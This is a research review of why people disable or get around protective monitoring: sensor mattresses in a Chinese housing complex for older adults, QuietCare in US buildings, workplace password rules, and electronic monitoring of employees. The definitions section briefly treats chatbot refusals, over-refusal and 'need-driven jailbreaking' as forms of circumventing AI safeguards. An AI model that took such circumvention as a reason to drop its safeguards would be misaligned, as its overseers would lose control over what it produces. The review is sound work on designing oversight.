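# How intrusive oversight provokes users to disable the safety features of AI systems

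## Why people get around safeguards meant to protect them

Many technologies protect people by monitoring them, checking what they do or limiting it. Sensors in a flat detect falls, a hospital scanner checks that a patient is getting the right drug, a camera in a car tracks the driver's gaze, and a chatbot declines requests that look dangerous. They work only while people leave them on and use them as intended, and many people do not. Researchers in ageing, medicine, computer security and artificial intelligence (AI) have all found users who switch such features off, feed them false input or use other products instead.

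*Renegotiating autonomy and safety* (Detels, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an 81-year-old in a Chinese housing complex for older adults who had a sensor mattress that measures breathing and heart rate and alerts a relative when the readings look wrong. When the resident came back from the bathroom, the alarm went off and the system telephoned the resident's son. The resident later unplugged it. Cases like this underlie the general claim that oversight that ignores people's legitimate needs can lose the protection that justified it. This case alone does not establish that claim. The resident might have minded the noise, the call to the son or being watched at all, and each problem would need a different fix.

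### Terms

A safeguard is any feature meant to prevent harm by watching, checking, restricting or interrupting what a person or an AI system does. Oversight is intrusive when it observes or restricts people more than they consider justified, or shares what it observes with people they did not choose. Under this definition, the people being observed judge what is intrusive, so two households can disagree about the same mattress. Another resident of the complex, whose spouse was nearly 90 and had high blood pressure, described the mattress as "like insurance".

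A legitimate need is a purpose that the safeguard's designers would accept if they knew of it, such as privacy at home, urgent care or lawful information. Circumvention is any act that stops a safeguard from working as its designers intended. "Workaround" is a narrower term for an informal practice that gets a task done when the official procedure blocks or slows it. Unplugging a mattress is circumvention but hardly a workaround, since it gets no task done.

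Friction means the time and effort a safeguard takes and the interruptions it causes, but not any loss of privacy. A false alarm is an alert, refusal or intervention when there was no danger. Coverage is the share of risky moments in which a safeguard is on and used properly. A device that detects emergencies almost perfectly in a laboratory can still have poor coverage in a bedroom if its user often turns it off or uses it incorrectly.

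A refusal occurs when a chatbot declines a request or redirects the conversation on safety grounds. Over-refusal is a kind of false alarm in which the chatbot refuses a harmless or legitimate request. Jailbreaking means trying to make an AI model produce something that it has refused or that its makers have set it to refuse. People jailbreak for fun, out of curiosity or to cause harm, and some do it to meet a legitimate need, which is called need-driven jailbreaking.

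### Four ways around a safeguard

The simplest way to get around a protective device is to switch it off, take it off or leave it in a drawer. This leaves a gap in the data that an operator could notice, but often nobody does. The residents whom Detels and colleagues interviewed unplugged and moved their devices without telling anyone.

Some people leave the safeguard running and feed it false signals. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999), a study of passwords at work, describes a man who borrowed colleagues' passwords for some of his transactions. He explained that the colleagues would take the blame if anything went wrong. The company's audit trail then pointed to an innocent person, which is worse for an investigator than having no trail, because a false record looks just like a true one.

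Others leave the device on and its readings accurate, but change their own behaviour so that nothing registers. *Living Inside the Black Box* (2026), a study of people under mandatory electronic monitoring, found that many wearers could not tell how the system would interpret what they did, so they restricted their movements and gave up optional activities that the rules allowed. The safeguard still works in such cases, but the wearer loses some freedom. Such behaviour is circumvention only when it hides what the safeguard exists to find. Detels and colleagues group two kitchen habits together, cooking on lower heat to keep the smoke detector quiet and moving the detector out of the kitchen. These should be treated separately, because a cook who turns down the heat gives up some freedom but still has a working detector, while a detector moved to another room may miss a kitchen fire.

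People can also get around a safeguard by switching to a tool that lacks it. This is easy for a chatbot user, who can open a rival product in seconds, but impractical for a nurse, who would have to change hospitals to avoid a safeguard on injections. The operator of the original tool sees only that someone has stopped using it, and may record fewer incidents as a result.

### Three theories and what they predict

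The psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance in 1966. When something threatens or removes a freedom people believe they have, they feel a motive to win it back, called reactance. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory*, its strength depends on how much the freedom matters and how severe the threat is, and the forbidden act becomes more attractive. Brehm and Thomas Hammock showed this effect in children who had been led to believe they could choose among several candy bars. When the researchers threatened that choice, the option under threat grew more appealing.

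Reactance theory predicts that people will resist safeguards most where they were free before and valued that freedom, as they are in their own bedrooms. They should show little resistance to a restriction they chose for themselves, or to one that took away nothing they thought was theirs. The theory also predicts that pressure to comply can backfire. The term can be confusing because writers use "reactance" for the behaviour as well as the motive. Detels and colleagues, for example, use it for residents' disengagement from their devices, but some of those residents unplugged the mattress because it gave off heat or felt hard under a summer mat, which is not reactance in Brehm's sense.

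A second line of thought comes from the philosophy of privacy. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, ties privacy to the norms of particular settings. Information must suit the setting where it is gathered (norms of appropriateness) and travel only as that setting allows (norms of distribution). Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates appropriateness with a doctor's visit, where a patient properly discloses a physical condition but not a salary. Later accounts of the theory, such as a summary on the Ars Electronica arts festival's website, also list people's roles and the principles of transmission, meaning the terms on which information passes between people. For example, a doctor who learns a fact in confidence may not repeat it.

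On this view, privacy differs from secrecy, and where data goes matters more than how much is collected. The theory predicts that people will accept close observation by a recipient who fits the setting but resist even light observation by one who does not. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* reports worries consistent with this. Participants asked who would see the data. They did not want their children to see them undressed or to know when they had company, and they feared that children who knew too much would start a conversation about moving out. These stated worries do not show what the participants would do with a device in the house.

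*Evaluating Smart Home Device User Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (2026) comes a little closer to measuring behaviour. Participants read a report about what their smart-home devices were transmitting. Those whose trust the report confirmed were more satisfied and, through that satisfaction, wanted to block fewer transmissions and were more willing to keep the devices. The sample was small, and the participants were volunteers who had installed a monitoring tool, so they may care about privacy more than most people do. They also reported what they intended to do rather than what they did.

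Few people openly oppose Nissenbaum's theory. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, itself a critique, mentions a review of scientists' discussions of the theory that found no one who disagreed with it. But the theory's predictions depend on a settled norm, and a family that got a sensor mattress last month may not have one. Parent and child may each feel sure of what is proper and disagree.

The third theory is about effort. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. Their decisions depended on the actual and expected drawbacks and benefits of complying. Beautement and colleagues argue that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance drops. Employers can shift that point somewhat, and should save employees' goodwill for the rules that matter most. A reasonable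 rule can therefore fail because other rules have already used up employees' willingness to comply. Seventeen interviews can show that employees weigh effort, but not where the threshold lies or whether there is a sharp one. A later analysis of 126 employees' reasons for breaking security rules, *Comply or die is dead*, similarly found that employees saw a conflict between security and productive work.

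Adams and Sasse had found much the same in the 1990s, in more detail. They collected 139 questionnaires, about half of them from a technology company, and held 30 interviews there and at a construction firm. Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Employees blamed the rules. One said he had to write his password down because the system forced him to change it every month. Another said constant changes made people choose passwords so simple that a cracking program would guess them in seconds. Many tried to comply by numbering a single word (name1, name2, name3), but people confuse similar items, so these passwords were harder to remember and employees wrote them down too.

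Staff at the two firms also made opposite complaints about shared passwords. The technology company insisted on individual passwords for group work, but its staff wanted shared ones. The construction firm used group passwords even for personal information such as email, and its staff emphatically rejected them. The idea of a compliance budget explains the first complaint but is a poor explanation of the second, since a group password is, if anything, less work. Contextual integrity easily explains the second, because personal email isn't meant for colleagues to read.

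Adams and Sasse describe a vicious circle. Getting around one rule lowers people's regard for the rest. The security department then concludes that staff are careless by nature and brings in stricter rules that demand more effort. Yet the staff did care about security. At the construction firm, where the threats were plain to see, they took exemplary care of their own passwords. This fits the benefit side of the budget, because people put up with more effort when they can see its purpose.

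All three theories may be true of the same person on the same night, but they predict different results if the safeguard is changed. The table applies each theory to the sensor mattress. Detels and colleagues recommend the second change listed.

| Change to the mattress | Reactance | Contextual integrity | Compliance budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers halve the false alarms | Little effect if the resident never chose the device | Some gain, as fewer calls reach the son, but he still receives the data | Clear gain |
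| The alarm alerts the resident first, and the son only if nobody responds | Gain, because the decision returns to the resident | Clear gain | Uncertain: the resident now has to answer every alarm |
| The maker adds a battery so that nobody can simply unplug it | More resistance, perhaps in another form | No gain, since the data takes the same route | Less circumvention, because it now takes more effort |

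The last row is the most useful because reactance and the compliance budget predict opposite outcomes there. The electronic monitoring study is suggestive, but it doesn't test these predictions. Its wearers could hardly refuse the device, but they experimented to learn how it responded, and some of those who succeeded gained a little more freedom. Blocking one way around a safeguard may therefore lead people to another that is harder to detect.

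### Rival causes

People fail to use safeguards for different reasons, and their behavior alone seldom reveals which one applies. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026), a paper on a robot that responds to emergencies in older people's homes, gathers earlier findings on why such technology fails in use. People forget wearable devices or find them uncomfortable. They resist cameras because they do not want surveillance at home. False alarms reduce their trust and the attention they pay to the next alarm. Many owners of an alarm pendant do not press it in a real emergency because they do not want to burden anyone. Of these reasons, only the objection to cameras is plainly about privacy. The pendant owners have not circumvented the safeguard, but they lose its protection just as they would if they had.

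Five causes need separating in any case of circumvention, and each would leave different traces:

- Lost privacy. People object to what the safeguard reveals or to whom. They should accept the same device once the data goes to someone else, or to nobody.
- Friction. The safeguard takes too much time or effort, or disturbs sleep. People should return to it when it becomes quicker or more comfortable, whoever is watching.
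- False alarms. These add friction, but they also give people a reason to doubt the true alarms. Circumvention should rise and fall with the error rate.
- A blocked task. The safeguard prevents something that the person has good reason to do. Circumvention should cluster around that task and be rare elsewhere.
- A wish to do what the safeguard rightly forbids. No improvement in comfort, accuracy or privacy would win these people back, and a designer who accommodated them would defeat the purpose.

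People often have several reasons at once for getting around a safeguard. The 81-year-old's mattress raised a false alarm, disclosed it to a son and disturbed him, all in one event. The causes are easier to separate in the password study. Most of its users had never considered that their employer might track what they did, so they cannot have been writing down or sharing passwords to escape observation. The one man who had made the connection used it to shift blame onto his colleagues. He was cheerful about his motive, but most people with something to hide would sooner complain about inconvenience, so studies that rely on stated reasons will probably count too many cases as friction and too few as evasion.

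Comparing a home, a hospital and a chatbot therefore means asking the same questions about each: who chose the safeguard, what it observes, who sees the result, what need it blocked, what people did about it, and how much protection they lost. At the technology company, for instance, the employer chose individual passwords, which gave it an audit trail of each person's use of the system. The rule got in the way of teamwork, and staff who found such rules senseless gave their passwords to other members of the group. Adams and Sasse do not say how many intrusions followed. The loss of protection is usually the hardest thing to measure. Detels and colleagues had no access to the sensor logs in the housing complex, so they could not check the residents' accounts against the system's record of when each device was on.

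## Older adults who unplug the sensors in their homes

The complex where the 81-year-old unplugged the mattress has 522 households. Residents live independently in their own flats, with healthcare workers on site, and some have children or grandchildren nearby. Two Chinese universities and the community's management centre ran the monitoring project, which installed free devices in 44 flats. Besides the mattresses, these included wristbands that tracked heart rate and other vital signs, infrared sensors that detected falls, terminals for calling help, and smoke detectors that could alert someone outside the flat. A few residents turned down the smoke and gas detectors, while others asked for extra fall sensors.

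Detels and colleagues followed 21 of the residents, aged 75 to 87, from December 2024 to March 2026. They watched technicians install the devices and talked informally with all 21, then recorded 35 conversations with 19 of them over three further phases. Twelve of the 19 took part more than once. The repeated visits mattered because the residents changed their minds, and a single survey in the first month would have found only their early approval.

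### From trust to habit

Nearly all residents welcomed the system at installation (phase 1), mostly because the management centre had organised the project and they considered its people reliable. Some also had medical reasons. One 83-year-old had fallen five times at home in three years. The children of a 75-year-old used to tell their parent not to lock the door from the inside, in case they ever had to get in. The resident said the children no longer had to worry once the sensors were there, so monitoring seems to have given this resident a little more privacy.

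When the researchers returned in November 2025 (phase 2), about eight months after installation, many residents had stopped using the mattress. Sleepers could feel its stiff optical fibres through the bedding, especially in summer, when people replace thick covers with bamboo mats. The mattress also raised false alarms. It inferred breathing and heartbeat from pressure, so sleepers who turned over could trigger an emergency alert to their children, who then telephoned. An 85-year-old put up with this many times before unplugging the mattress. The 81-year-old's spouse found the alarm itself frightening.

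By the time of the longest interviews (phase 3, December 2025 to February 2026), hardly anyone wore the wristband. Smoke detectors mostly stayed on, though often in a new place. Residents kept their emergency buttons even when they had given up the mattress. A button observes nothing and takes no effort until someone presses it, so residents who kept it may have objected to being watched, to being bothered, or to both.

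By March 2026 (phase 4) the complaints had died down, but the mattresses stayed unplugged. "I do not think about it much," a 78-year-old said of the system. Anyone looking only at complaints would have concluded that things had improved since November. Detels and colleagues don't report how many residents stopped using each device, and they chose some of the later interviewees for experiences relevant to the emerging analysis. The study therefore shows how people gradually stop using a safeguard, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

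### Managing what the family can see

Detels and colleagues explain these events as visibility management, meaning residents' efforts to shape what the system detects about them and so what their relatives and carers can see. Residents guess how others will interpret the data and act on that guess, sometimes before any alarm has sounded. The researchers describe three forms of visibility management and assess how each affects safety and autonomy.

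The first is reactance, a term the researchers use more broadly than Brehm did, to cover any withdrawal from the devices. An 85-year-old who slept better without the sensor mattress pushed it aside. "If something happens, something happens," the resident said, adding that they did not want to think about it every night. According to the researchers, such people gain autonomy and lose safety. That seems right, and this resident had clearly considered the trade-off.

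The second form, preemptive behaviour, means changing a routine so that no alert occurs. A 79-year-old learned to control the heat when cooking, some residents changed how they lay on the mattress, and the household of an 87-year-old moved its smoke detector because steam kept setting it off. Detels and colleagues conclude that preemptive behaviour reduces both autonomy and safety, but this is true only of the different acts taken together. The careful cook loses only some freedom, while moving the detector, like unplugging a mattress, gives up safety for autonomy. The researchers describe the moved detectors this way when they first report them.

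In the third form, performative compliance, people keep using a device they consider unnecessary because the data reassures someone else. The 79-year-old cook valued the mattress because his children could "see that Dad slept well". Detels and colleagues say this preserves safety "in a narrow technical sense" but reduces autonomy. Both parts of that judgement are questionable. The mattress can detect an emergency equally well whether he keeps it on for his children or for himself, so the protection is real. And a father who wants his children to worry less is pursuing his own aim, even if he would not have chosen the device for himself.

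By contrast, another 79-year-old, who had suffered from insomnia for years, did not want their children to see sleep, heart or breathing data, because it would worry them and help nobody. This is the study's clearest case of an objection to lost privacy, and an accurate and comfortable mattress would not have resolved it.

The three forms describe acts rather than types of people. The father who kept the mattress on for his children had earlier unplugged it because it gave off heat, and he also adjusted his cooking. Visibility management explains well why he changed his cooking and kept the mattress on, but it does little to explain why he had unplugged it.

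### Sensors for sick days

Many residents settled on a compromise that Detels and colleagues call conditional use. They left the mattress unplugged while they felt well and meant to plug it in when they felt ill. The 81-year-old plugged it in on nights when something seemed "a bit off". The 85-year-old who had pushed the mattress aside planned to start using it if any discomfort appeared.

The mattress, unlike a thermometer, is meant to detect trouble that nobody expects. People who use it only when they feel unwell lose its protection on ordinary nights, when it might be the only thing to register a change in their breathing. On the nights they do use it, they are already on guard and may have told someone or put the telephone within reach. Their own sense of their health is also no help in an emergency that comes without symptoms. How much protection is lost overall depends on how many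 emergencies give some warning.

Yu, Huang and Yang (2023), in *Long-Term Adoption or Abandonment of Smart Technology*, interviewed 26 people in Nanjing who were using home-care technology or had given it up. One long-term user's devices sent blood pressure and blood sugar readings to a care platform every day. The platform once warned of a stroke risk, and the hospital found signs of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. Someone who took readings only on bad days might have missed the warning.

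The preference behind conditional use also appears outside China. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* reports a survey of 112 people aged 50 and over in the New York region. When respondents imagined being sick, their odds of accepting as many sensors as needed were 2.21 times as high as when they thought about their lives in general. The odds of accepting several sensors in the bedroom were 3.66 times as high in sickness as in health, and in the bathroom 3.41 times as high. The proportion willing to share the data with family stayed at 71%. This suggests that conditional users mainly judge whether they need the device, and that their separate judgement about who may see the data changes little with illness.

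In discussion sessions accompanying the survey, participants also insisted on being able to turn monitoring on and off, partly to protect grandchildren and house guests. Providing such a switch respects a legitimate need and also makes it easier for people to use monitoring only under certain conditions.

The couple who called the mattress "like insurance" applied the same rule, but for them the condition for plugging it in was always met because one spouse was nearly 90 and had high blood pressure. They had used it since installation. Detels and colleagues treat this household as a limit of their theory, which assumes that residents do not feel an acute need for protection. Only people with serious health problems, such as heart conditions, reported using the mattress continuously for their own safety. Yet this same couple moved their smoke detector because of false alarms.

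Steady users may be more common in the complex than in the study, because some of the residents in the poorest health had cognitive or physical problems that kept them from giving interviews.

### Discomfort, false alarms and calls to the children

The residents gave two main reasons for unplugging the mattress, discomfort and alarms. The discomfort was friction unrelated to privacy, since the mattress would feel just as hard under a bamboo mat if it transmitted nothing. The alarms combined several causes, as they had for the 81-year-old.

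One 83-year-old resident wanted the alarm to sound at home without alerting the son, because anyone who heard it could telephone him or call 120, China's ambulance number. The project had sent alerts to carers in case the older person could not call. Residents replied that calling a distant son was slower, and one resident's spouse worried that the son would become annoyed with his parents. These complaints are about who receives information and who decides what to do with it, so they concern both privacy, in Nissenbaum's sense, and autonomy.

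Detels and colleagues also detect a fear of appearing unable to live alone. The New York participants voiced that fear openly, but none of the residents Detels and colleagues quote do so; they talk about not troubling their children. Either worry can lead people to unplug the mattress, but the remedies differ. Parents who fear losing their independence need some control over what the data can be used to justify, while those who fear being a burden mostly need the phone calls to stop.

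The use of QuietCare, an American monitoring system, is close to a test of the change the 83-year-old wanted. The system uses a temperature sensor and sensors on the refrigerator and on the bathroom, bedroom and apartment doors to detect departures from a person's routine. When there has been no movement for too long, a call centre calls the resident first, then the family, and sometimes sends for emergency services if nobody answers. In *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values*, Berridge, Chan and Choi (2019) interviewed 41 people in six subsidised apartment buildings for older people, where the housing organisation had offered QuietCare for six years at $5 to $15 a month. The interviewees were 20 residents (five of whom had given up the system), 11 family contacts and 10 staff. At the time, 23 residents were using QuietCare, and eight had stopped in the previous twelve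 months.

Calling the residents first did not stop false alarms from reaching their children, who were interrupted at work or drove long distances to check on a parent. Chinese and Korean immigrants gave up the system at the highest rate, which the social workers attributed largely to a fear of burdening their children. The parents, not the children, begged the social workers to let them out of the programme.

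Part of the trouble was that call-centre operators opened every call in English and brought in an interpreter only afterwards, which alarmed residents who did not speak English. One social worker taught clients to repeat the word "Chinese" if a call came, but a resident pointed out that under stress people forget everything except their own language. After one false alarm, firefighters broke down a Korean-speaking resident's door while she was out. The building's superintendent told her to pay for it, and she could not argue with him in English. She gave up the sensors, and two years later the memory still upset her. Routing alarms to the resident first evidently works only if the resident is there to take the call and can understand it, and even then each false alarm is a burden.

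Two earlier papers come from the same buildings. Berridge (2015), in *Active subjects of passive monitoring*, describes residents who adopted the system, refused it, dropped it or put it to creative "misuse". Berridge puts that word in quotation marks because these practices were meaningful decisions by active users. Many found that the technology's built-in assumptions about how older adults live disrupted their days. For example, an alert that goes off when nobody has come through the bedroom door in the morning suits only people who keep regular hours. Residents cared about safety, but also about autonomy, privacy, control and contact with others. The relatives and staff driving the project thought mainly of safety and efficiency.

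Berridge's *Breathing Room in Monitored Space* uses 49 interviews to study how the sensors affected privacy. The 2019 study also included 49 interviews, because eight of the ten staff among its 41 participants gave two each. The three papers therefore probably draw on the same round of fieldwork and should count as a single piece of evidence.

In Nanjing, the city government supplied devices such as bracelets and emergency buttons, together with three free home visits a month, and a platform matched requests with nearby staff. Yu and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 14 of whom had given up the technology. The researchers deliberately recruited both current and former users, so these numbers can't be used to estimate the abandonment rate. People who quit complained about slow replies, a motion monitor that flashed a blinding red light when they went to the bathroom at night, and charges for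 extra visits at two or three times the normal rate. One sometimes took the day's pills before the nine o'clock reminder, then could not be sure of having taken them when it sounded, and at times believed they had taken a double dose.

Other reasons had more to do with dignity and company. One person secretly switched off a shrill voice-triggered alarm whenever guests came, so it would not frighten them. Another tried to discuss changes to the care plan with a visiting nurse, who refused and referred the patient back to the institution. A third feared that relatives would visit less often once the data reassured them. This worry does not fit the usual idea of intrusive oversight, because the person wanted more attention from family and expected the sensors to replace it. The father in the housing complex believed the opposite, that his data would make his children "care about me more".

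### Who wanted the sensors

Many people later gave up these devices, so their original consent may have meant less than it seemed to. In the QuietCare buildings, the social workers who promoted the system were also among the few outsiders whom immigrant residents trusted. A Chinese-speaking social worker told Berridge and colleagues that she knew residents didn't like the system, but that they accepted it because she had promoted it, it cost only five dollars, and they did not want to give her a hard time. The social workers also avoided the words "monitor" and "watching" when explaining the sensors. According to reactance theory, people tolerate restrictions they have chosen, but residents who accepted the sensors as a favour to someone else had hardly chosen them in that sense.

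Some residents rejected the idea behind the system. None of the more than 200 Russian-born residents signed up. Most already had an emergency button through Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and social workers said these residents wanted help from a person. Several Chinese and Korean residents did not want a rescue that might prolong a severely impaired life, and said, "When the time comes, I am ready." Better sensors would not have persuaded these residents, so their refusal should not be treated as a design fault.

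Families can exert the same pressure. In *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) studied ten pairs of mothers and adult children in the United States. The mothers lived alone, had several chronic conditions and received home-delivered meals. The researchers interviewed mother and child separately about three technologies and counted how many were open to using each one now or later.

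| Technology | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and her adult child disagreed, the child favoured the technology. Both generations defined privacy in much the same way, as freedom from being watched or told what to do, but they disagreed about what would violate it. Three of the children were already considering a camera and said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, but all three mothers strongly opposed one. Mothers worried that their children would find out about a romance, or would catch them taking forbidden food from the refrigerator, which is also the child's reason for watching.

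All ten children doubted that their mothers would understand the devices, and seven thought full understanding was unimportant, but every mother could explain what each device collected and who would see it. Nine of the children were confident that they could persuade their mothers to accept the devices. Nobody in the study was using the technology, so Berridge and Wetle cannot show what happens after a mother gives in. The QuietCare residents give some idea, because many of those who had agreed to use the system to please a social worker came from the groups that later quit most often.

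### When the family sees nothing

Long-term monitoring does not always provoke resistance. *How do I compare to the other people?* (Caldeira, Nurain and colleagues, 2023) followed 12 people in a small Midwestern city who lived alone with a motion sensor in every room. In 77 interviews over two and a half years, participants said the sensors did not affect their behaviour at home, and few expressed concern about privacy. Most stopped noticing the sensors within a month. When the researchers suggested a control for pausing the system, participants saw no need for it. Two disliked the bathroom sensors, and one of them moved hers because it was "staring me in the eyes" while she brushed her teeth. The sight of it bothered her, but she left it running.

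Caldeira and colleagues suggest that people were relaxed because only the researchers could see the data. Contextual integrity would predict that, but the comparison with the Chinese complex cannot prove it because the two groups differed in other ways. No alerts went to relatives, so no false alarms woke them, and nobody had to sleep on the equipment. The participants were younger, between 65 and 78 at the start, and all rated their health as good or excellent. They had volunteered for a local university's study, while some of their friends found the idea alarming. The study is good evidence that people can live with sensors for years without trying to defeat them, but it doesn't show whether they were relaxed because of who received the data or because the sensors didn't disturb anyone.

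It also reports that six participants had mixed reactions to graphs of their movements. They liked figures that made them seem active, such as the time they spent away from home, and questioned the sensors when the figures were unflattering. Their doubts were sometimes justified, since the system put a few people's average time outdoors at an implausible two minutes or so a day. One participant was annoyed to rank near the bottom for time spent in the kitchen, although she had no wish to spend more time there.

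By phase 4, engineers in the Chinese complex had connected the mattresses to residents' smartphones, so residents could see their own sleep scores and graphs of their heart rate and breathing for the first time. An 80-year-old began checking them every morning. The father who had kept the mattress on for his children told Detels and colleagues that he now benefited from it too. Others weren't interested, including an 83-year-old who felt fine and saw no need to look. Residents still unplugged the mattress when they felt well and left their wristbands off, and the 87-year-old's smoke detector was still away from the kitchen.

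This is weak evidence about the lasting effect of returning data to residents, because that phase included only seven interviews, averaging 11 minutes, and the app was still new. Residents could now read about the night the next morning, but in November they had asked for an alarm that alerted them before it alerted their children, and that was still only a recommendation.

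## Employees under electronic monitoring

Employees can seldom switch off monitoring without permission, the way residents of the Chinese housing complex could by unplugging a mattress, because the employer owns the computer or the till, decides what it records and can dismiss anyone who interferes with it. Reactance theory predicts that people who cannot switch monitoring off will resist in other ways, while the compliance budget suggests that most will put up with it.

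Electronic performance monitoring is the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how people do their jobs. Employers log keystrokes, track vehicles by GPS and film workplaces. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a marketing company in Florida that takes a screenshot of its employees' desktops every ten minutes. Much of this monitoring is meant to raise output rather than prevent harm. Only some of it is a safeguard, such as software that detects theft or a system that checks whether hospital staff clean their hands.

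### Cheating under surveillance

*Stripped of agency* (2023), by the same researchers, presents evidence that monitoring can backfire. The researchers first surveyed more than 100 employees across the United States, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, disregarding instructions, damaging property, stealing office equipment and deliberately working slowly.

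These acts leave the monitoring software running, but the behaviour it was meant to deter becomes more common. Oversight can therefore fail even when the software records everything.

A survey like this cannot show that monitoring caused the misconduct. Employers may install monitoring where staff already steal, or a badly run company may both distrust its staff and give them reasons to misbehave. Employees also reported their own misconduct, and monitored employees may remember or admit more of it than unmonitored ones. Thiel told BRINK News, in *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, that employees act out more "once monitoring is introduced", but the survey compared monitored employees with unmonitored ones, not the same people before and after monitoring began.

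The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 US employees. They gave everyone several tasks and warned half of them that they would be monitored electronically. Everyone then had an opportunity to cheat, and those who had been warned cheated more. Thiel and colleagues do not report the size of this effect in their article for managers.

Their explanation is that people behave well partly because of rewards and punishments and partly because of conscience, and that monitoring weakens conscience. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the authority figure in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. People who feel less responsible for their conduct can more easily do things they would otherwise consider wrong. This differs from reactance, which should make people resist the restriction itself because they want a freedom back. People who have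 handed over responsibility may not resent the monitoring at all.

Perceived fairness weakened the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully an administrator treated participants and whether participants received a promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated were less likely to cheat. Thiel and colleagues conclude that fair treatment protects people's sense of agency, but retaliation would explain the result equally well, since people denied a promised reward have an obvious reason to take something back. Some of the answers about responsibility may also have been excuses, if participants gave them after cheating.

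### Results across many studies

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples, including one from Thiel and colleagues. It reported each result as a correlation from -1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | -0.10 |
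| Stress | 34 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 32 | -0.01 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or deviance | 11 | 0.09 |

The last figure supports Thiel and colleagues, but only weakly. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the differences between people in how much they misbehave. The results also varied a lot between studies. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimate, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in more than a quarter of settings. Most of the pooled evidence also has the same weakness as the survey, because all the studies of misconduct relied on reports by the employees or their co-workers, and only one took place in a laboratory.

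The finding on performance is firmer, because most of those studies were experiments and the average is very close to zero. But the laboratory participants were often undergraduates doing trivial tasks, such as putting wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Most of the field studies took place in call centres, and half of all the studies date from 2009 or earlier, before many employers began tracking people who work at home. On average, monitoring was unrelated to stress in the laboratory, but the correlation was 0.16 in the field, where people's jobs were at stake and the monitoring lasted longer.

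A second group of researchers, Ravid, White and colleagues, examined whether the purpose of monitoring matters. Their 2020 draft, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73 samples. Monitored people felt a greater invasion of privacy than unmonitored people, with a correlation of 0.34. This was the largest average in the comparison, but it came from only four samples, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.04 and 0.64.

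Monitoring for administration or safety was associated with slightly better attitudes to work (0.05), while monitoring for performance was associated with worse ones (-0.20). Attitudes were worst when monitoring had no stated purpose (-0.27), but this figure came from three samples and might be due to chance. Stress rose by about the same amount whatever the stated purpose. The larger final version, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

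According to contextual integrity, the purpose of monitoring should matter, because norms about where information may go depend on what it is for. But Siegel and colleagues found no reliable difference between monitoring for performance and monitoring with no explanation, and they had too few studies to test how monitoring meant to help employees develop affects satisfaction or stress. Explaining the purpose of monitoring may make employees more receptive to it, but employers should not expect the explanation to reduce stress.

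### Theft from restaurants and false claims online

Some monitoring reduces misconduct. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) examines 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that adopted software for detecting theft by staff. The firms introduced it at different times, so changes in restaurants that already had it could be compared with changes in those that did not. The paper reports that theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because workers changed their behaviour, not because the firms replaced them. Restaurant revenue rose by about 7%, according to *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud* (Washington University in St. Louis). Workers also earned more in legitimate tips.

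This software searches sales records for suspicious patterns. It reveals little about a waiter's private life, and it prevents only theft, which is not a legitimate need. The theft figures would omit any theft the software couldn't detect, but higher revenue suggests that staff did not simply find other ways to steal as much.

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, measured cheating directly. Using the name of a real start-up, with its approval, they hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, for a final sample of 3,907 workers. Each worker earned $1.50 for filling in the contact forms on five interior designers' websites. Workers could also telephone the designers for a bonus of 10 cents per voicemail or 25 cents per completed survey. The researchers secretly owned the websites and telephone numbers and made sure nobody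 answered, so anyone who claimed to have completed a survey was lying.

Some workers read that the company would review the quality of a random 5% of jobs. Others read about its ethical values or its charitable giving, and some read both a values message and the warning about reviews.

| What workers read | Claimed a false bonus | Skipped at least one website |
|---|---|---|
| No extra message | 10.7% | 22.0% |
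| Ethical values | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| Charitable giving | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| Possible review | 6.9% | 19.8% |
| Ethical values and possible review | 7.3% | 17.7% |
| Charitable giving and possible review | 6.0% | 18.5% |

The warning alone cut the share of workers who claimed a false bonus by about a third. It did less to stop them from skipping websites, and that effect was not statistically reliable in the full sample. This makes sense, because a worker had little reason to think an employer could check a form on someone else's website.

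However, the warning made workers feel less trusted. Among those who received it, 72.3% agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78.1% of the others. Adding a values message to the warning achieved little. Burbano and Chiles suggest that the loss of trust kept workers from feeling that they shared the company's values, but they acknowledge that one message may have substituted for the other. Either way, workers who received both messages cheated less than those who received neither.

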